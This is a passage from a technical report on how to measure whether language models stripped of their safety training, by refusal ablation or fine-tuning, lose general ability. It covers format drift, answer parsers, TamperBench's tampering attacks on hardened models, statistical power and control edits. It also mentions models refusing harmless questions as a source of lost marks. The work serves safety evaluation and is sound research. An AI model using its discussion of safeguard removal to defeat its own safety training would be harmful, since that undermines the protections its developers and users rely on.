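Research on other kinds of fine-tuning also suggests that testing only in English is not enough. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (*The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, 2026) fine-tuned six small models on harmless data in nine languages. Perplexity on English text showed no damage in any of them. But in the models trained on Irish, perplexity on Irish text changed widely, falling for Gemma and Qwen and rising for Llama. Poor translations may partly explain this, since native speakers judged 17% of the sampled Irish training translations inaccurate, compared with at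 most 2% for any other language.

Model size and the amount of training probably matter too. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found that small models fine-tuned on large datasets were the most likely to forget languages missing from the fine-tuning data. Lightly fine-tuning a large model may therefore do little harm, but nobody appears to have tested this by having models stripped of their safety training write in those languages.

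A model can also keep its knowledge but answer in the wrong language. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) used only English data to train models to forget particular material. Afterwards, Qwen2 gave most of its answers in Chinese, whatever the language of the question, while Llama 2, which was trained mainly on English, did not switch languages. The grader compared each answer with a reference text in the language of the question, so it gave Qwen2's Chinese answers to questions in other languages no credit, even when they were right.

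## When is a lower score only a change of format?

The grader that gave Qwen2 no credit for correct answers in Chinese was scoring form as well as content. The same thing can happen in English. Asked which organ produces insulin, a stripped model might write "It's the pancreas" where the original model wrote "The answer is (B)", and an answer parser that looks for a letter will mark the reply wrong. This format drift lowers the score without any loss of knowledge. Its effect has ranged from nothing in some models to more than 20 points in others, but in the best-documented case it explained less than a third of the drop.

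### Splitting a score into three shares

For a test in which the model writes its answers,

$$\text{score} = a \times r \times c,$$

where $a$ is the share of questions the model attempts, $r$ is the share of those attempts in which the parser finds an answer, and $c$ is the share of the answers it finds that are right. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 questions.

| | Attempted | Readable | Right, if readable | Score |
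|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 80% |
| Stripped version | 1,000 | 875 | 700 (80%) | 70% |

If the 125 unreadable replies are right as often as the others, they contain another 100 correct answers. A person who graded every reply by hand would then give both models 80%, and the ten-point fall would be entirely due to format.

Somebody has to read those replies, because they may be worse than the rest. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) sorted the outputs that its parser couldn't read into contradictory answers (47%), answers buried in thousands of tokens (31%) and endless repetition (22%). It describes these as real faults in the models but leaves them out of the accuracy figures, which makes the models that failed most often look better than they are. Unfinished responses also lower $r$, and a better parser can't fix that when the model never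 wrote an answer.

The formula also assumes that an unreadable answer earns nothing, but some graders match it to one of the options, which can earn marks. Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, studied models that answer questions about images. One model, asked whether an industrial part was defective, replied "The object is a nail." The benchmark's grader picked the option with the most similar spelling, which was "Yes", and marked it correct. Of 110 replies from two models that lacked a clear letter, only 23% committed to an answer, but this grader gave marks for 72%. Counting unreadable replies as wrong lowered the two models' scores by 21 and 22 points. The scores of three other models, which gave clear letters, didn't change. So if an original model gives clear letters and its stripped version doesn't, the choice of grader affects only the stripped version's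 score.

A parser can also find an answer and misread it, which lowers $c$ instead of $r$. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) compared a parser with a language model that graded the content of the same answers, for 36 unaltered models. On multiple-choice tests, the parser's score for Llama 3 8B was too low by 23.3 points. Only 0.9 of those points came from replies in which the parser found no answer, and the rest came from answers it extracted but failed to match with the correct one. For the four Gemma 3 models, the parser's scores were within 0.3 points of the content grades, so the same parser's accuracy can differ greatly between model families.

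### Two parsers, one set of answers

An evaluator who has saved the outputs can score them again with a different parser, without running the model again. Verma did this with Qwen3-8B's answers to GSM8K. Taking the last number in each reply gave 90.37%, and taking only a number after a "####" marker gave 87.87%. A third rule, which searched for certain phrases and equals signs, gave 54.59%.

Using the same parser for both models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. *vSkipper* (2026), a paper on speeding up models by skipping some of their layers, compared an adapted model with its base on GSM8K. The adapted model sometimes added a line such as "Confidence: 95%" after its answer, so the last-number rule took 95 as the answer. The base model sometimes wrote a dollar sign before the number, which the strict rule couldn't read. Each rule therefore penalised a different model. *zip2zip++* (2026),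 a paper on representing text with fewer tokens, also scored its models with both rules. The table gives the change in GSM8K score, in points.

| Comparison | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted model against its base, *vSkipper* | +5.3 | −5.5 |
| Newer token compression against none, *zip2zip++* | −15 | −7 |
| Older token compression against none, *zip2zip++* | −33 | −39 |

In the second row, about half of the loss under strict scoring came from format. In the third, strict scoring made the loss look smaller because the uncompressed model scored only 37% under the strict rule, compared with 75% under the looser one, so it had fewer points to lose. Format problems in the original model can therefore hide damage in the altered one.

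*vSkipper* adopts a combined rule that uses the strict reading where there is one and the last number otherwise. This works for the two faults the paper reports, but another model could have a third.

### A hardened model that left out the letter

The clearest case is one of the hardened Llama 3 8B chat models that Hossain and colleagues tested. Its developers had used a defence called TAR. Before any tampering, it scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended model scored about 45%. In 22% of its responses, it wrote out the text of an option instead of the letter the prompt asked for. The undefended model always gave a letter.

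Hossain and colleagues then gave a language model each question and its options and had it grade the same responses. The score rose to 24%, still far below the other hardened versions, which scored 40% or more.

The parser could read a letter in 78% of the responses. It marked 18% of all responses correct, or about 23% of those it could read. The content grader raised the score by six percentage points by marking correct about 27% of the responses without a letter. The model was roughly as accurate without a letter as with one, and in both cases much less accurate than the undefended model.

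The main text of the paper attributes eight points of the fall to format, but the two scores in its appendix, 18% and 24%, differ by six. Rounding doesn't quite explain the discrepancy, since the unrounded scores can differ by at most seven points. Format accounts for 22% to 30% of the fall of about 27 points, depending on which figure is used. TAR's developers had themselves reported a loss on MMLU, from 67.3% to 54.7%.

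This model was an exception in TamperBench. Hossain and colleagues also ran the content grader on other combinations of model and attack, and it agreed with the parser 98.4% of the time. On their 560-question test, that leaves about nine disagreements. A model that starts at 45% can lose about 25 correct answers before it exceeds their 10% limit, so nine disagreements would rarely change the verdict, even if they all shifted the score in the same direction. When the researchers inspected the disagreements, they found that the content grader was usually more accurate, but they kept the parser because it was cheaper and disagreements were rare.

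These results are hard to reconcile with the 23-point error that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found for an unaltered Llama 3 8B. The prompts probably explain much of the difference. TamperBench put solved examples before each question, so the model could imitate their format, while Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues gave only an instruction. The parsers also differed. A high average agreement can hide an exception like the TAR model, so an evaluator should check the rate of missing letters for each model.

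Changing the prompt is another check, though it may also change the task. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that all 12 of its fine-tuned models did worse than the original on commonsense questions, by 3.0 points. When the researchers repeated the same 300 questions and asked for only a letter, the fine-tuned models scored 1.7 points higher than the original, and the researchers withdrew their claim. But the new prompt also removed the reasoning, so the models may still have become worse at reasoning their way to an answer. On logic questions, the original model scored 29.6% with the letter-only prompt, below the 33% expected from guessing, so that prompt could not be used to test logic.

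### Faults in the set-up

A model can copy from the solved examples that are meant to keep its answers readable. After Hossain and colleagues hardened the Llama 3 8B chat model with another defence, CTRL, it kept repeating the answer to one of the examples instead of answering the question, and its MMLU-Pro score dropped to about 8%. The score was still 8% when they removed the examples from the prompt, which shows that the copying was a symptom of real damage. The model now repeated the word "assistant", repeated the list of options or answered wrongly. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same mixture of data produced the same copying, so removing safety training by fine-tuning could plausibly cause it too.

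Other faults have nothing to do with the model's weights. The chat template alone can change a score considerably. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six models on 200 mathematics questions with and without their chat templates, and all six scored lower with the templates. If an evaluator ran the original model without its template and the stripped version with one, the stripped version could look damaged even if the two had identical weights.

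Fafuła found a subtler fault of this kind in his study of share predictions. The stripped Gemma 4 came with an older chat template than the original, which wrapped the model's instructions in programming brackets and replaced the line breaks with codes. The model still produced valid decisions, and Fafuła noticed the fault only because he compared the exact text and number of tokens that each model received. He discarded the runs and repeated them with the original's template. The rise in optimism he had predicted was stronger in the new runs, so a fault in the set-up can also hide an effect of stripping.

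A different template file isn't always a problem. The stripped Qwen3 also came with a different file, but the file produced identical input, and the token counts matched in all 1,080 combinations of share and week. Comparing the models' inputs is a better check than comparing their template files.

Fafuła's earlier pilot study had a worse fault. It compared an original and a stripped model that two different programs had converted to low numerical precision to save memory. The stripped model almost never stated low confidence, which suggested that stripping removed doubt. At full precision, however, the stripped Gemma model stated low confidence more often than its original. The models' calls were also less stable in the pilot, changing over five repeated runs in 45% of cases, compared with 5% to 9% in the final study. Fafuła blames the mismatched conversions for the false finding, but the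 pilot also had a patched template and other modifications, so the conversions may not have been the only cause.

The software that runs a model can also change its score. Verma cites a survey by Pape and colleagues in which one reasoning model's GSM8K accuracy varied by 16.6 points across five such programs, with the same weights, prompts, precision and hardware. Some of the differences came from default settings that a user could correct. If an evaluator reruns only the stripped model and takes the original's score from its published model card, the difference between the scores may therefore come partly from the set-up.

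### When a gain hides a loss

Each of the three shares can also rise. Removing a model's safety training may stop it from refusing harmless questions, which raises $a$, and fine-tuning may teach it the expected answer format, which raises $r$. Either gain can cancel a fall in $c$.

Suppose the original refuses 100 of 1,000 harmless questions and gets 720 of the other 900 right, for a score of 72%. The stripped version attempts all 1,000 and gets 740 right, for a score of 74%. The table shows two ways that could happen.

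| | Right, of the 900 the original attempted | Right, of the 100 it refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 720 | 0 | 72% |
| Stripped, no loss | 720 | 20 | 74% |
| Stripped, with a loss | 666 | 74 | 74% |

In the last row, the model has lost 54 correct answers on questions that the original could already answer, but its score has gone up. Comparing the overall $c$ of the two models doesn't reveal this loss, because $c$ also falls from 80% to 74% in the middle row, where it falls only because the new questions are harder. To detect the loss, the evaluator has to score the 900 questions separately.

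Refusals can distort a score much more. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) tested 25 leading models on logic puzzles hidden in collections of invented documents. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.023 out of 1 for recovering the facts, because the developer's content filter blocked 585 of its 600 attempts. On the 14 puzzles it answered, it scored between 0.91 and 1.00. Removing safety training from a model's weights wouldn't affect such a filter, but a model that itself refuses harmless questions would lose marks in the same way.

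The best measurements of gains from format come from models trained to solve mathematics problems. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) studied four pairs of models, each a base model with 7 billion parameters and a version trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. On MMLU, MMLU-Pro and a science test, the average gain from training was 22.5 points with parsers taken from public code, but only 4.0 points with a single parser that accepted an answer either in a box or in the text. The base models mostly stated their answers in a sentence, while the trained models more often put them in a box, which the public parsers checked first. Lyu attributes 82% of the reported gain to format, or 77% when independent language models read the answers instead.

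Lyu applied these parsers to tests that the parsers' developers don't use them for, so published gains may be less inflated. On one larger pair, with 32 billion parameters and a different training method, almost none of the gain came from format. But on the four smaller pairs, scores rose substantially while the answers barely improved. If safety training were removed by fine-tuning on examples that end in the form a parser expects, a similar gain could hide a real loss of 10 or 15 points.

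Format can affect a base model's score even more. *Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026) reports that one such model scored 0 on 200 tasks, mainly because it didn't reliably end with the required answer line. When the researchers read some of its responses, they found correct reasoning. Almost any training that taught the model to write that line would have looked like a large gain in ability. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports that, under a strict scoring rule, instruction tuning raised one model's score on an arithmetic task from 13.8% to 26.3%, and another kind of training lowered a second model's from 26.3% to 10.9%. Neither score changed much under a more tolerant rule.

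There appears to be no published study of models stripped of their safety training that measured both a gain from fewer refusals or better formatting and the loss that gain concealed. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) did find small gains when it tested four models after refusal ablation. On a shortened HellaSwag, two models gained 0.9 and 1.2 points and the other two lost 0.9 and 1.3, while MMLU scores stayed level or fell by up to 3.6 points. HellaSwag doesn't normally require a written answer, so gains that small are more likely due to chance than to fewer refusals or better formatting.

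### Can a little retraining bring the score back?

If a model still has an ability but no longer shows it on a test, a small amount of harmless retraining might bring the score back. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025; not the MT-Bench team) tested this idea in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a new model on biographies of 100,000 fictional people, with details such as birthdays and employers, and taught it to answer questions about them. Then they trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on questions about the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

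To find out whether the old facts were gone, the researchers briefly retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies taken during those first 150 steps, and to 96% for copies from the end of the training on new people. The model could not have worked out one fictional person's birthday from another's, so the facts must still have been in its weights. The measure of recovered accuracy was also stricter, since the whole answer had to match and not only its first token.

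Recovery after retraining is harder to interpret when the benchmark tests a skill. If a stripped model scores better on GSM8K after retraining on mathematics problems, it may have relearned the mathematics. The evaluator could instead retrain both the stripped model and the original on easy questions from another subject, such as geography, that end in the same answer format. Suppose the original then goes from 80% to 82% and the stripped model from 70% to 81%. The gap has shrunk from 10 points to 1, and easy geography questions are unlikely to have taught the model arithmetic, so most of the gap was probably due to format. If the scores had instead risen to 85% and 75%, the 10-point gap would remain.

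The retraining should also be brief, since a model can learn a format quickly. *WildSci* (2026) trained a model on multiple-choice science questions. The parser could read 88.86% of the model's MMLU-Pro answers after five training steps and about 95% within 20. Accuracy kept rising after that, which the researchers attribute to better reasoning. A score that recovers within a few steps is therefore better evidence of format drift than one that takes thousands of steps to recover.

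A failed recovery doesn't prove that the ability is gone. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain why with experiments on small models and on OLMo 2 1B, a general-purpose model. Training on new facts can shift the model's internal representations of all its old facts in the same direction. This shift pushes the model's answers towards those of the new facts but leaves the differences between the old facts mostly intact, so the old facts are hidden rather than erased. The representation of each old fact also drifts separately, and this slower change does erase the fact.

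When the researchers taught OLMo arbitrary facts about invented people, its recall of old facts collapsed, then partly returned as training continued, even though the training data never included the old facts again. When they taught it the manufacturers of real products, recall never returned. Subtracting a single component from each change in the weights restored most of the old facts in that case too, so an evaluator who only waited for the score to recover would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone. The reason for this difference in recovery is uncertain, because the two kinds of new fact differed in several ways and OLMo is the only pretrained model in the study.

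Nobody appears to have published a recovery test on a model whose safety training was removed. Such a test would be most useful when the removal was done by fine-tuning, where large losses such as Halloran's could partly reflect abilities that are hidden rather than lost. Refusal ablation uses no new training data, so there is less reason to assume that the same mechanism applies.

### When format is part of the ability

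A person who asks which organ produces insulin can use "It's the pancreas" as easily as "(B)", but a program that sorts thousands of answers by letter can't. When the hardened Llama model left out the letter, it made grading harder and also failed to follow an instruction. *zip2zip++* reports that the compressed models that often missed the required answer template also did worse on IFEval, and it treats keeping to a template as part of instruction following.

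Whether format drift counts as a loss therefore depends on what the test is meant to measure. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues argue that keeping to a format is an important ability but shouldn't affect a score for knowledge or mathematics. Someone assessing what a stripped model could tell a malicious user should rely on the content grade, because that user can read an answer in any format. A developer who plans to build the model into software also needs the strict score.

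Reporting the two separately also avoids counting the same fault twice, once as lost knowledge and again on IFEval. If the unreadable replies in the first example were right as often as the rest, the stripped version would score 80% for knowledge, the same as the original, and its 12.5% rate of leaving out the requested letter would be reported separately.

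## How large and how careful must a test be to show that nothing was lost?

The fewer questions a test has, the more likely it is to miss a real loss. Two models rarely get exactly the same score, even when the grading is fair, so evaluators usually ask whether the gap could be due to chance and, if it could, report that the stripped model lost nothing. Suppose the original model answers 14 of 20 questions correctly and its stripped version answers 11. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the results are also consistent with a true loss of 40 percentage points.

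### Setting the margin in advance

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the model has lost enough to matter, and the evaluator needs evidence to reject it. The evaluator chooses a margin, the largest loss that would not matter, then calculates a confidence interval for the true loss. The model passes only if the whole interval lies below the margin. With the usual 90% interval, a model whose true loss is as large as the margin has only a 5% chance of passing. A full equivalence test also rules out gains larger than the margin, but a claim that nothing was lost needs only the check on losses, called a non-inferiority test.

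A difference can be real and still too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, used an equivalence test to check whether models' scores in the two languages were within 10 points of each other. Four of the 12 models showed a statistically significant difference in a paired test, but the difference was never more than 4.8 points, and all 12 passed the equivalence test.

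Researchers have to set the margin before they see the data, because afterwards they can always pick one slightly larger than the loss they measured. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026), which compares compressed programming models, reports that its 3-point margin was chosen after the results were known. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, set a margin of 0.3 rating points beforehand, which was smaller than any effect the judge had flagged as noticeable in pilot runs. Most people who claim equivalence don't state a margin. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original and found none with a margin set in advance.

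Hossain and colleagues did set a limit in TamperBench, allowing MMLU-Pro accuracy to fall by 10% of its starting value, but they applied it to the measured score and not to a confidence interval. The limit also lets weaker models lose a larger share of their lead over random guessing. A model that starts at 45% may lose 4.5 points, about an eighth of its lead, while one that starts at 20% may lose 2 points, about a fifth of its lead. On a short test, chance alone could easily produce a 2-point fall.

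### What 560 questions can show

The standard error of a score is the typical size of its chance error. For a model that gets 45% of TamperBench's 560 MMLU-Pro questions right, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{560}} \approx 0.021,$$

or 2.1 points. If two such models answered separate sets of 560 questions, the standard error of the difference would be 3.0 points, and the 95% interval would extend 5.8 points either way. That is wider than the 4.5-point fall the limit allows. Even two identical models would break the limit about one time in 15.

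Giving both models the same questions removes much of this error, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, show that when there is no true loss, the standard error of the difference depends only on the number of questions, $n$, and the share $p$ that exactly one of the models gets right:

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p}{n}}.$$

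They give 10% as a typical value of $p$ for models altered to run more efficiently. With 560 questions, the standard error is then 1.3 points and the 95% interval is ±2.6 points, less than half as wide as before.

Suppose the original gets 252 of the 560 questions right and the stripped version 242, a fall of 1.8 points. The stripped version misses 33 questions that the original got right and gets right 23 that the original missed. The table shows what an evaluator could conclude from those results with and without pairing.

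| Analysis | 90% interval for the true change | Rules out a 4.5-point loss? | Rules out a 2-point loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the scores as independent | −6.7 to +3.1 points | No | No |
| Comparing question by question | −4.0 to +0.4 points | Yes | No |

Both intervals include zero, so neither analysis finds a significant loss. Only the paired analysis shows that the model stayed within the limit, and even it doesn't rule out a loss of about 4 points. The paired analysis requires the result for each question, not just the two totals, and most papers and model cards leave those results out.

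### How many questions are enough?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for planning a test. When each model answers each question once and every answer is right or wrong, it is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_1 + z_2)^2\,p}{d^2},$$

where $d$ is the loss to detect. Setting $z_1 = 1.96$ limits false alarms to 5%, and $z_2 = 0.84$ gives an 80% chance of detecting a loss of that size. If 10% of answers change correctness, detecting a one-point loss takes

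$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.10}{0.01^2} \approx 7{,}800$$

questions. That is about six times the size of GSM8K and 14 times the size of IFEval. The next table shows the smallest loss that each test would detect 80% of the time.

| Test | Questions | If 10% of answers change | If 20% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 6.9 points | 9.8 points |
| IFEval | 541 | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| TamperBench's MMLU-Pro sample | 560 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
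| GSM8K | 1,319 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, all questions | 12,032 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

MT-Bench needs a separate calculation because its judge grades replies from 1 to 10. The two replies in each conversation are related, so it is safest to count conversations rather than replies, and there are only 80. Suppose the difference between the two models' average grades for each conversation has a standard deviation of 1.5 across conversations. The smallest fall the test would reliably detect is then 0.47 points, about four-fifths of the gap between the scores of the smallest and largest Llama 2 chat models. Detecting a fall of 0.1 points would take nearly 1,800 conversations.

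Ruling out a loss uses nearly the same formula, with $z_1 = 1.645$ and $d$ as the margin. If the stripped model has truly lost nothing, ruling out a one-point loss takes about 6,200 questions. If it has lost half a point, the true loss is only half a point below the margin, so the test needs four times as many questions, about 25,000.

Singh used the answers that changed in published tests, mostly of compressed models, to calculate how many questions a test needs. Ruling out a 2-point change typically requires 800 questions on IFEval, 1,184 on GSM8K and 2,164 on MMLU. IFEval has fewer questions than that, and GSM8K has just enough in the typical case, but a quarter of the GSM8K comparisons would have needed more than 3,000. Singh's formula gives an 80% chance of success only when the evaluator tests for losses alone. A test that also rules out gains needs about 39% more questions.

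A claim that nothing was lost covers every ability, so the model has to pass every test. An undamaged model with an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only an 11% chance of passing all ten. Raising that 11% to 80% takes more than twice as many questions on each test.

Related questions also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Miller gives the example of MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 versions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, but accounting for the shared problems gave 1.62. Underestimates like this seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical test software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small, which would make the correct confidence intervals about 1.7 to 2.5 times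 as wide as the reported ones.

### When a search picks a lucky result

All these calculations assume that the evaluator didn't use the score to choose the model. But Hossain and colleagues used it to choose from each set of 40 versions, keeping the most compliant one that passed the 10% limit. A version could pass because it had lost little, or because it had lost more but scored well by chance on the 560 questions.

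Suppose 20 of the 40 versions truly lose 3 points, the other 20 lose 6, and the versions that lose more also comply more. With a limit of 4.5 points and 10% of answers changing, about 17 of the first group and two or three of the second pass. The search then keeps the most compliant version that passed, which comes from the second group if any of that group passed. If the chance errors were independent, more than nine searches in ten would select a version whose true loss exceeds the limit. In practice, the versions all answer the same questions and share some of their errors, so the true figure would be lower.

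Hossain and colleagues' data give some support to the assumption that compliance and damage go together. Across their 48 pairs of models and attacks, larger rises in compliance tended to come with larger falls in MMLU-Pro scores (correlation −0.39). The bias hardly affects their conclusion that current defences fail, because a model that has lost 6 points instead of 4.5 can still do harm. The bias matters more to anyone who cites the selected models as evidence that fine-tuning can remove safety training with almost no loss.

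The remedy is to test the chosen version again on new questions. MMLU-Pro has about 11,500 questions outside the sample, and a paired comparison on all of them would have a standard error of about 0.3 points. The same check would help with losses reported on model cards. If somebody makes ten equally damaged versions, tests each on 1,000 questions and publishes the one with the highest score, its measured loss could be about 1.5 points too small on average.

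### Variation between runs

Fine-tuning the same model twice on the same data doesn't produce the same result, because chance affects details such as the order of the examples. A number called the random seed controls these details. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much the seed matters. They fine-tuned two small models on two harmless sets of instructions, with five seeds for each combination, then gave each resulting model 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, one seed produced a model that fulfilled 73% of the requests and another produced one that fulfilled 82%.

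They also tested individual models five times each at a temperature of 0.7. The results varied from run to run, generally more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals. Raising the temperature from zero to 0.7 increased average compliance in the fine-tuned Llama models, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that someone who ran only one seed might have concluded the opposite.

These figures measure willingness to answer, not capability, and capability may be more stable. There seem to be no comparable published figures for the capability scores of stripped models. If the true loss varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the result from one seed could be about 4 points from the method's average, however many questions the evaluator asked. Averaging five seeds would reduce that to about 1.8 points.

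Edits that involve no fine-tuning can also give varying results. Singh compared two compression methods that each use a small random sample of text to decide how to store the weights. Drawing a different sample reversed which method scored higher in five of eight comparisons. Nobody appears to have run the same check on refusal ablation, but the twelve stripped versions of Gemma 4 12B described earlier lost between 0 and 22.4 points on MMLU-Pro. A test of one version, though good evidence about that version, is therefore weak evidence about the method.

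Even an unaltered model can give different answers on different hardware. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly affects the total, and a tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. Kübler and colleagues point out that this happens even at temperature zero, and that processing a request alongside different ones can be enough to cause it. They cite Yuan and colleagues, who found that such changes, which in theory should make no difference, moved reasoning models' accuracy by up to 9%.

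### A test that could support the claim

The table lists what a convincing test would include. No published study of a stripped model seems to have all of it.

| Part of the test | Reason |
|---|---|
| Same software, hardware, chat template and answer parser | Any of these can change a score. In one of Singh's checks, a new parsing rule moved GSM8K from 23.2% to 56.6%. |
| A second run of the original | It shows how much scores vary when the model hasn't changed. |
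| Several seeds, or several separately made edits | One version may be unusually good or bad. |
| Control edits of equal size | They separate the effect of removing refusal from the effect of disturbing the weights. |
| Harmless fine-tuning | It does the same for removal by fine-tuning. |
| A version with a known loss | If the test misses this loss, it could also miss one in the stripped model. |
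| Written answers | Letter probabilities can't reveal damage to writing. |
| Long outputs | Rare errors add up, and some models never finish. |
| Several languages | English scores may hold up while another language gets worse. |
| A stated confidence for each answer | Two equally accurate models can differ in calibration. |
| People reading a sample | Parsers and judge models misread unusual output. |

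*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* has the best example of a control edit. Besides ablating refusal, the researchers removed a random internal signal from the same six models in the same way. The random edit changed MMLU scores by −0.6 to +0.5 points. In Qwen3-32B, refusal ablation lowered the score by 2.1 points, while the random edit raised it by 0.1. This might mean that refusal and general ability are entangled in that model, or the drop might be chance. If 10% of answers changed, there would be about a one in five chance of seeing a difference that large in at least one of six undamaged models. The result is therefore only a reason to test Qwen3-32B on more questions.

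One control edit isn't enough, because random edits also vary in their effects. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B claimed to have meant its own replies more often than replies that somebody else had started. This gap was 27.6 points before any edit and ranged from 6.0 to 15.8 points after ten random edits. A random edit might also disturb a model much less than refusal ablation does, even when the method is the same. An evaluator can check this by measuring the teacher-forced divergence of both edited models on the same ordinary text, then choose control edits whose divergence matches that of refusal ablation.

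When safety training is removed by fine-tuning, the control model should get the same amount of training on harmless examples. The choice of examples matters, since Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the effects of harmless fine-tuning varied with the model and the task. Fraser and colleagues used a second useful control, a model fine-tuned on its own answers so that it went through training without learning much that was new. Its compliance with unsafe requests rose far less than when it trained on people's answers to the same questions. If a stripped model lost 5 points on GSM8K and a model trained on its own answers lost 4, most of the loss would come from the training process, not the removal of refusals.

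Kaplan shows why it is useful to include models with a known loss. The study tested two deliberately degraded versions of a model. Earlier tests had measured their losses at 0.59 and 1.05 rating points. The new test detected both losses and ranked them correctly, but the earlier figures differed from the new results by about a factor of two, partly because the new test added multi-step problems. To check a test of a stripped model, the evaluator could compress the original until it lost about as much as the margin allows. If the test couldn't tell this copy from the original, it would not be precise enough to support a claim that the stripped model kept its abilities.

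A small sample is enough to rule out frequent failures. If a reader checks 60 randomly chosen long answers and none break down, the true failure rate is probably below 5%, because at a 5% rate, 60 answers would include at least one failure about 95% of the time. Ruling out a 1% rate takes about 300 answers with no failures. Unaltered models also fail, so the reader should check the original model's answers too, without knowing which model wrote which.

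### What a small budget should buy first

The full test requires about 180,000 written answers if an evaluator runs all of MMLU-Pro, IFEval and GSM8K twice on the original model and once each on five stripped versions, five controls and one version with a known loss. Testing long outputs or other languages would add more. A laboratory deciding whether to release a model's weights can probably justify that much testing, but somebody who has edited a model at home can't.

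The easiest improvement is to save the result for every question and compare the models question by question, which requires no new answers from them. Kübler and colleagues have published a script that does this for widely used test software, and *evalci* (2026) is a software library for the same kind of analysis. With enough questions, this paired analysis can detect small losses. In one of Kübler and colleagues' examples, an alteration lowered average accuracy over several tests by only 0.79 points, and the paired analysis gave strong evidence that the loss was real. Publishing the results for each question would also let others repeat the calculation with a different margin.

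The first new runs should be two of the original model and one of the stripped model on GSM8K and IFEval, all with identical software. These runs produce about 5,600 answers, and both tests require the model to write. If 10% of answers change, GSM8K can usually rule out a loss of more than 2.2 points and IFEval a loss of more than 3.4. MMLU-Pro is better for ruling out smaller losses because it has many more questions. Kübler and colleagues dropped almost half of its questions and kept most of those whose answers changed, but they were studying cheaper ways to run models, and stripping may affect different questions.

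IFEval has a fixed set of prompts, but the models can answer each one several times. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that randomness in a model's answers usually contributes more error than the choice of questions, so averaging repeated answers can make much smaller differences detectable. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, averaging ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Miller advises against lowering the temperature instead, because this changes the behaviour under test and can increase the error.

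Next, somebody should read 60 long answers from each model. This takes a day or two and could reveal loops, changes of language and other faults that no short test would find. After that, a second stripped version is probably more useful than another benchmark, at least when the claim is about a method. Control edits can wait until there is a loss to explain. Tests in other languages can also wait, unless the model card lists those languages as supported.

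A developer who can't do more testing can still make a narrower claim, such as "On GSM8K, this version loses at most 2.5 points, with 95% confidence." The benchmark's 1,319 questions can support that claim, and readers can decide whether a loss of that size matters.
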